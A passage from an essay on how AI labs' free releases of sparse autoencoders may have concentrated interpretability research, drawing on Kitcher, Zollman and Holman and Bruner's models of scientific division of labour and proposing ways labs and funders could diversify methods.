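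Outside researchers took up weak-to-strong generalisation. During 2024, groups at MIT and Stanford published mathematical accounts of when a student model can outperform its teacher. But OpenAI disbanded the Superalignment team in May 2024 after its two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, had left. Leike moved to Anthropic, where he planned to continue working on the problem. Weak-to-strong generalisation doesn't appear to have dominated research on supervising AI the way SAEs dominated interpretability, though there seems to be no count of papers on it.

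If that impression is right, a lab can't concentrate a field on a topic just by publishing a well-known paper, sharing code and offering grants. SAEs had other advantages. Three labs were working on them at once, lab staff were mentoring newcomers, and anyone could download the trained components or browse their latents on a website. The weak-to-strong project also lost its original team within half a year, while the interpretability teams at Anthropic and DeepMind carried on. We can't tell from one case which of these differences mattered most.

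The two cases also overlap somewhat. OpenAI announced grants alongside the weak-to-strong paper and listed interpretability among the topics they could support, so some of that money may have paid for research on SAEs.

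## When steering by release helps and when it harms

Even if free tools did draw researchers to sparse autoencoders (SAEs), interpretability may have gained from it. A field makes little progress if every group invents its own method and nobody can build on anyone else's results. But if almost everyone relies on one method from one supplier, the supplier's mistakes can affect the whole field.

### What researchers gain from a common tool

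Results are easier to compare when researchers study the same object. Google released the language model BERT in 2018, and so many people studied it that the work got its own name, "BERTology". Besiroglu and colleagues found 65 papers at the 2021 NeurIPS conference that investigated BERT models or ran experiments on them, about 3% of all the papers there and more than three times as many as in 2019. Anyone who doubted a claim about BERT could check it on the same weights. Gemma Scope helped SAE researchers in the same way. Teams that compared its SAEs with simpler methods didn't have to wonder whether a worse result came from a team training its own SAEs badly.

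Releases also let poorer groups take part. Besiroglu and colleagues found that academic labs' share of the notable AI models using the most computing power fell from about 65% in the early 2010s to about 10% in the early 2020s. Most universities could hardly study large models without companies' releases. This is a strong argument for releasing something, but a weaker one for releasing SAEs in particular, because a lab could also help by sharing computing time, labelled data or code for several methods.

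A popular tool should also get more testing. Researchers used Gemma Scope to expose serious weaknesses in SAEs, but most of those studies involved DeepMind staff, so they are poor evidence that outside users will find a tool's faults on their own. Most people download a tool to do something with it, and comparing it with a linear probe might undermine their result.

### One fault in many studies

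When many teams use the same SAEs, any fault in those SAEs can affect all of their results. For example, DeepMind trained Gemma Scope's chat SAEs without real conversations, so ten studies of chat behaviour that used them might agree with one another and all be misleading.

Suppose n studies measure how well SAEs do some task, each with a typical error of one point. Let ρ be the share of the variance in these errors that comes from the SAEs they have in common. The typical error of their average is then:

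error = √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

For ten studies with nothing in common, the error is about 0.3. If ρ is one half, the error is about 0.7 and stays there however many more teams use the same SAEs. A single study with another group's SAEs could reduce the error more than a hundred repeats with the same ones. So it is valuable that Kantamneni and colleagues repeated their core probing experiments on Llama, using SAEs that DeepMind hadn't made.

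### Why some people should use the less promising method

In *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, Kitcher (1990) imagines a group of chemists who want to find the structure of a molecule. They can use X-rays, or they can guess and build models. They all agree that X-rays give each of them a better chance, so they all choose that method. Each choice is sensible, but together they leave the group relying on a single method. In Kitcher's story, only model-building would have worked, so the chemists never find the structure.

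Kitcher's real examples include continental drift. In the 1920s and 1930s, geophysicists seemed to have shown that no force could move the continents. A few geologists, notably Alexander du Toit, kept developing the idea anyway, and Kitcher thinks geology was better off for it.

Suppose n of N researchers use method A and the rest use method B. Let p₁ and p₂ be the chances that A and B would succeed with unlimited effort, and let k measure how quickly additional people bring a method towards that limit. In one version of Kitcher's model, the chance that the group succeeds is:

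p₁(1 − e^(−kn)) + p₂(1 − e^(−k(N − n)))

The group's chance of success is highest when the number of people using A is n = N/2 + (ln p₁ − ln p₂)/2k. If the invented values are N = 100, p₁ = 0.5, p₂ = 0.3 and k = 0.05, 14 people can achieve about half of what a method allows. The group has a 50% chance of success if everyone uses A. The chance is 74% if 55 people use A and 45 use B, because those 45 people would have added less than three percentage points by using A. But if k were only 0.004, 100 people would be too few to divide, and the chance would be highest with everyone using A.

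Kitcher also shows that selfish scientists may divide their work better than high-minded ones. Suppose the discoverer wins a prize, and everyone using the successful method is equally likely to be the discoverer. Some people would then switch from A to B, where having fewer rivals gives them better odds. With the numbers above, the group would settle at 66 people on A and 34 on B, with a 73% chance of success, which is almost the best possible.

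Kitcher uses the same k for both methods, but a free tool would raise it for only one of them. If a release doubles k for A to 0.1, the best number of people on A falls from 55 to about 41, because fewer people can now do nearly everything A allows. But 67 prize-seekers would choose A, one more than before. The release still raises the group's chance of success slightly, to 74%, but a better division would have raised it to 78%. When a method has only a handful of users, though, a tool that makes each of them more productive can be a good reason for more people to join. SAEs may have been in that position in early 2024 and overcrowded a year later, but nobody has measured this.

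People can also get stuck on A if B needs a critical mass. In another version of the model, a few people working on a method achieve very little, and progress speeds up as more join. Suppose either method reaches its full potential with 30 people, and all 100 researchers use A. Each has a 0.5% chance of the prize. Someone who moved to B alone would have about a 0.1% chance, but if ten people moved together, each would have almost 0.8%. Kitcher therefore sees some benefit in laboratory heads who can move their whole group to a new method. AI labs can do this too. The OpenAI group that trained sparse models from scratch could start on an approach that would have been hopeless for a lone student.

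Kitcher assumes that everyone knows and agrees on each method's chances of success, that researchers are interchangeable and that A and B can't both succeed. He admits these are idealisations but says dropping the last assumption makes the algebra longer without changing the main conclusions. If the two methods succeeded or failed independently, the 55–45 split would still give a 61% chance of at least one success.

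Kitcher also assumes that people can recognise a correct answer. Of his assumptions, this one fits interpretability worst. Nobody has a list of a model's true concepts, so no result could settle the question the way finding a molecule's structure would. On the web page *Division of Cognitive Labor*, the philosopher Michael Weisberg explains that he and Ryan Muldoon have criticised Kitcher's model. They instead treat possible approaches as points in a landscape that scientists learn about only by exploring it. In those terms, a release makes one region much easier to explore, and people may stay there without learning what the other regions contain.

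### When a group agrees too soon

In papers from 2007 and 2010, the philosopher Kevin Zollman modeled scientists who learn which option is better by trying it. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) explains his model with doctors who choose between two drugs. Drug A works half the time. Drug B works either 50.1% or 49.9% of the time, and the doctors don't know which. Each doctor prescribes the drug they think is better and sees the results of the colleagues they are in touch with. If all the doctors come to believe drug B is worse, they stop collecting evidence about it.

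A doctor who sees s successes among n patients on drug B updates the odds that it is the better drug:

new odds = old odds × (0.501/0.499)^(2s − n)

Suppose drug B is better, but one batch of 1,000 patients has only 480 successes. About one batch in ten is that bad or worse. A doctor who was 53% confident in drug B drops to 49% and stops prescribing it. If all the doctors see this batch and little else, everyone who was less than 54% confident stops at once. If the doctors are connected in a ring, so that each sees only two neighbours' results, most of them don't see the bad batch and continue to test drug B. Zollman found that groups with more connections agreed sooner but were more likely to agree on the wrong drug.

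Rosenstock and colleagues ran the model at least 10,000 times for each of many settings, with groups of 4 to 100 researchers. Less communication helped only when there were few researchers, they collected little data at a time, and the two options were almost equally good. In other cases it only slowed the researchers down. The size of the difference between the options matters a great deal because chance alone typically moves the number of successes in 1,000 patients by about 16. On average, a drug that works 50.1% of the time will have one more success than drug A, which works 50% of the time, while a drug that works 55% of the time will have 50 more.

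SAEs and linear probes differed enough at detecting harmful requests that one careful experiment could show it. The problem was that researchers hadn't run that experiment, and hardly that they communicated too much. The results of steering models with SAE latents depend heavily on how people choose the latents, so a few early studies could more easily mislead everyone.

In Zollman's model, the danger is that people stop testing an option too early. They were never likely to stop testing linear probes, which anyone can train in an afternoon. But they might have stopped testing SAEs after March 2025, because a widely read post from a respected team could have persuaded everyone to drop them at once. The free SAEs reduced this danger, since anyone who still believed in the method could keep testing it without having to train their own.

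### Bias without corruption

Companies can also have an interest in which method wins. *Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (Holman and Bruner, 2017) starts from a medical disaster in which doctors widely prescribed drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats, hoping to prevent heart attacks. Bernard Lown of Harvard, who had proposed the idea, warned in 1979 that such drugs could be dangerous. His group treated only high-risk patients and judged drugs by how many patients died, which took years to measure. Other researchers, including Joel Morganroth, judged them by whether the heartbeat became regular, which took days or weeks.

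Drug companies funded the researchers who used the quick measure, and arranged for Morganroth to chair a conference on how regulators should evaluate the drugs. His measure slowly became the default, even among researchers without company money. Robert Winkle, another early enthusiast, lost his contracts after he noticed potentially deadly side effects. In 1989, a large trial showed that the drugs made patients much more likely to die. By one estimate, the drugs had killed tens or even hundreds of thousands of people. The companies had chosen Morganroth because of the views he already held, and he hadn't changed those views for money.

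Holman and Bruner adapted Zollman's model to show how this can happen. In their version, 20 honest researchers test whether a drug that works 45% of the time is better than no treatment, which works 50% of the time. The researchers' methods differ, and some make the drug look better than it is. A company pays for more trials by any researcher whose method exaggerates the drug's benefit by more than a set amount. Occasionally a researcher leaves, and the replacement copies the method of a remaining researcher. Researchers who run more trials are more likely to be copied.

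Suppose each of the 20 researchers runs 75 trials per round, and five of them use methods that suit the company. Without funding, newcomers copy one of those five 25% of the time. If the company pays for each of the five to run 20 more trials, this rises to 30%, and with 100 more, to 44%. In the simulations, even modest funding made the group noticeably less likely to settle on the better option, although no researcher had changed methods for money. If all the researchers used the same method, the funding had no effect, because the company could not select researchers by method.

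The history of SAEs resembles that of the heart drugs in some ways. Sparsity and reconstruction, like a regular heartbeat, were quick to measure but turned out to be poor guides to what people wanted. Free SAEs made their users more productive, and newcomers learned from productive people. But anyone could use the SAEs, including critics, whereas the drug companies picked whom to fund. DeepMind also had little money at stake in whether SAEs beat linear probes, and its team published the unfavorable results.

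The model also leaves out the important possibility that researchers will test their own methods. In the real case, many company-funded researchers helped lead the trial that exposed the drugs, much as DeepMind's staff helped expose the weaknesses of SAEs.

Steering by release is more worrying when outsiders judge whether a lab's commercial models are safe, because those outsiders may depend on the lab for tools, mentors and future jobs. If the lab mostly helps people whose methods tend to give reassuring answers, those methods could spread even if everyone involved is honest.

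### What a lab can do at little cost

A lab could release simple baselines with its tool, such as code for linear probes and steering vectors, labelled examples, and scores for every method on the same tasks. This would take very little work and compute compared with training hundreds of SAEs. It would also make the alternatives easier to use, so the release would pull people less strongly towards one method. The baselines have to be good, though. Kantamneni and colleagues found that SAE probes can look better than they are if the ordinary probes see only the last token of each prompt. A lab that wants its tool to look good might not notice such a handicap, so somebody else should choose the baselines.

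Publishing failed uses of a tool takes a few weeks of writing but saves other people from repeating them. Rosenstock and colleagues' results suggest that sharing more evidence is usually the better policy, though Zollman's trap is still possible if a single failure persuades everyone to abandon the tool. A useful report would therefore state which SAEs the team used, what else it tried and whether better training might help, as DeepMind's post largely did.

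A lab could also say early that it is losing confidence in a method. DeepMind did so in March 2025, eight months after it released Gemma Scope, and the blogger agarriga's account suggests that opinion changed afterwards, perhaps too far. An early warning takes almost no effort, but it rests on less evidence, so it should give reasons and a degree of confidence instead of a verdict. More users would also see the warning if it were on the download page. Google was more hopeful about the tools in its announcement of Gemma Scope 2 than the team was in its own recent post, and many people will have read only the announcement.

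A release that includes several methods can still concentrate research on one approach. Gemma Scope 2 includes SAEs, transcoders and crosscoders, but all three learn a large set of sparse directions, so they may share the same faults. Sharkey and colleagues distinguish reverse engineering, which covers all three, from concept-based interpretability, which starts with a concept and looks for the parts of the network that represent it. A more varied release would support both. The concept-based part would need little compute, but collecting well-chosen examples for each concept takes careful work. No lab seems to have tried this on a large scale, so nobody knows whether users would still choose the SAEs.

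### Infrastructure, tests and money from elsewhere

The National Deep Inference Fabric, a publicly funded American project at Northeastern University, runs large open models on shared computers and lets outside researchers read and change the models' activations over the internet. Researchers can use it to train probes or to work with SAEs, so it steers them less towards a particular method than a set of trained SAEs does. Its staff still have to choose which models to host, and they can't offer Claude or Gemini without agreement from Anthropic or Google.

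Such projects need expensive hardware and permanent staff. Besiroglu and colleagues argue that national facilities could buy and maintain hardware more cheaply than separate universities. They want these facilities to favour work that companies are likely to neglect, in which they include interpretability. Interpretability may not be the best choice, since it was the second most common topic among the safety papers Delaney and colleagues collected from three companies. Public computing time might diversify research more if it went to the less popular kinds of interpretability. For closed models, Besiroglu and colleagues suggest controlled access and outside audits.

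Shared tests have fewer drawbacks, and there is better evidence that they can change minds. DeepMind's team cited disappointing results on probing, unlearning and steering as reasons for changing course. SAEBench added practical tasks to SAE comparisons, but it mainly helps people choose between SAEs. A researcher deciding whether to use SAEs at all learns more from tests like AxBench, which compare SAEs with prompting and simple vectors. Chanin also found that several of SAEBench's measures were too noisy to distinguish similar SAEs. And SAEBench isn't fully independent of the labs, since Nanda co-authored it. More repeated runs would help reduce the noise, and including some test designers with no connection to a lab would make the tests more independent.

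Finally, funders can reserve money for approaches that labs neglect. Delaney and colleagues recommend backing different approaches from the companies', and found three that may progress slowly without outside money: safety by design, the safety of interacting AI systems, and small demonstrations of misaligned behaviour. They add that a funder must also ask whether a neglected approach is promising and whether it could do harm. Charitable money doesn't automatically add variety. In 2024 it paid for much of the shared SAE infrastructure, when three labs were already working on SAEs.

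How funders choose researchers also matters. Holman and Bruner added an independent funder to their simulation that supported anyone who ran more than 75 trials. This made the bias worse, because a researcher who ran 60 trials alone and 20 more with company money now qualified for the independent funder's money too. When the funder ignored the company-funded trials, the group did considerably better. An interpretability funder could likewise discount the advantage an applicant gets from a lab's tools or mentors, though it would be hard to tell how much they contributed to a paper. The evidence for this policy comes only from a simulation, and Holman and Bruner acknowledge that it may be unpopular.

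Kitcher's point about critical mass also applies to grants. If a neglected method needs ten people before it produces anything, a funder should pay for one group of ten instead of ten separate students, each of whom would have good reason to go back to SAEs.
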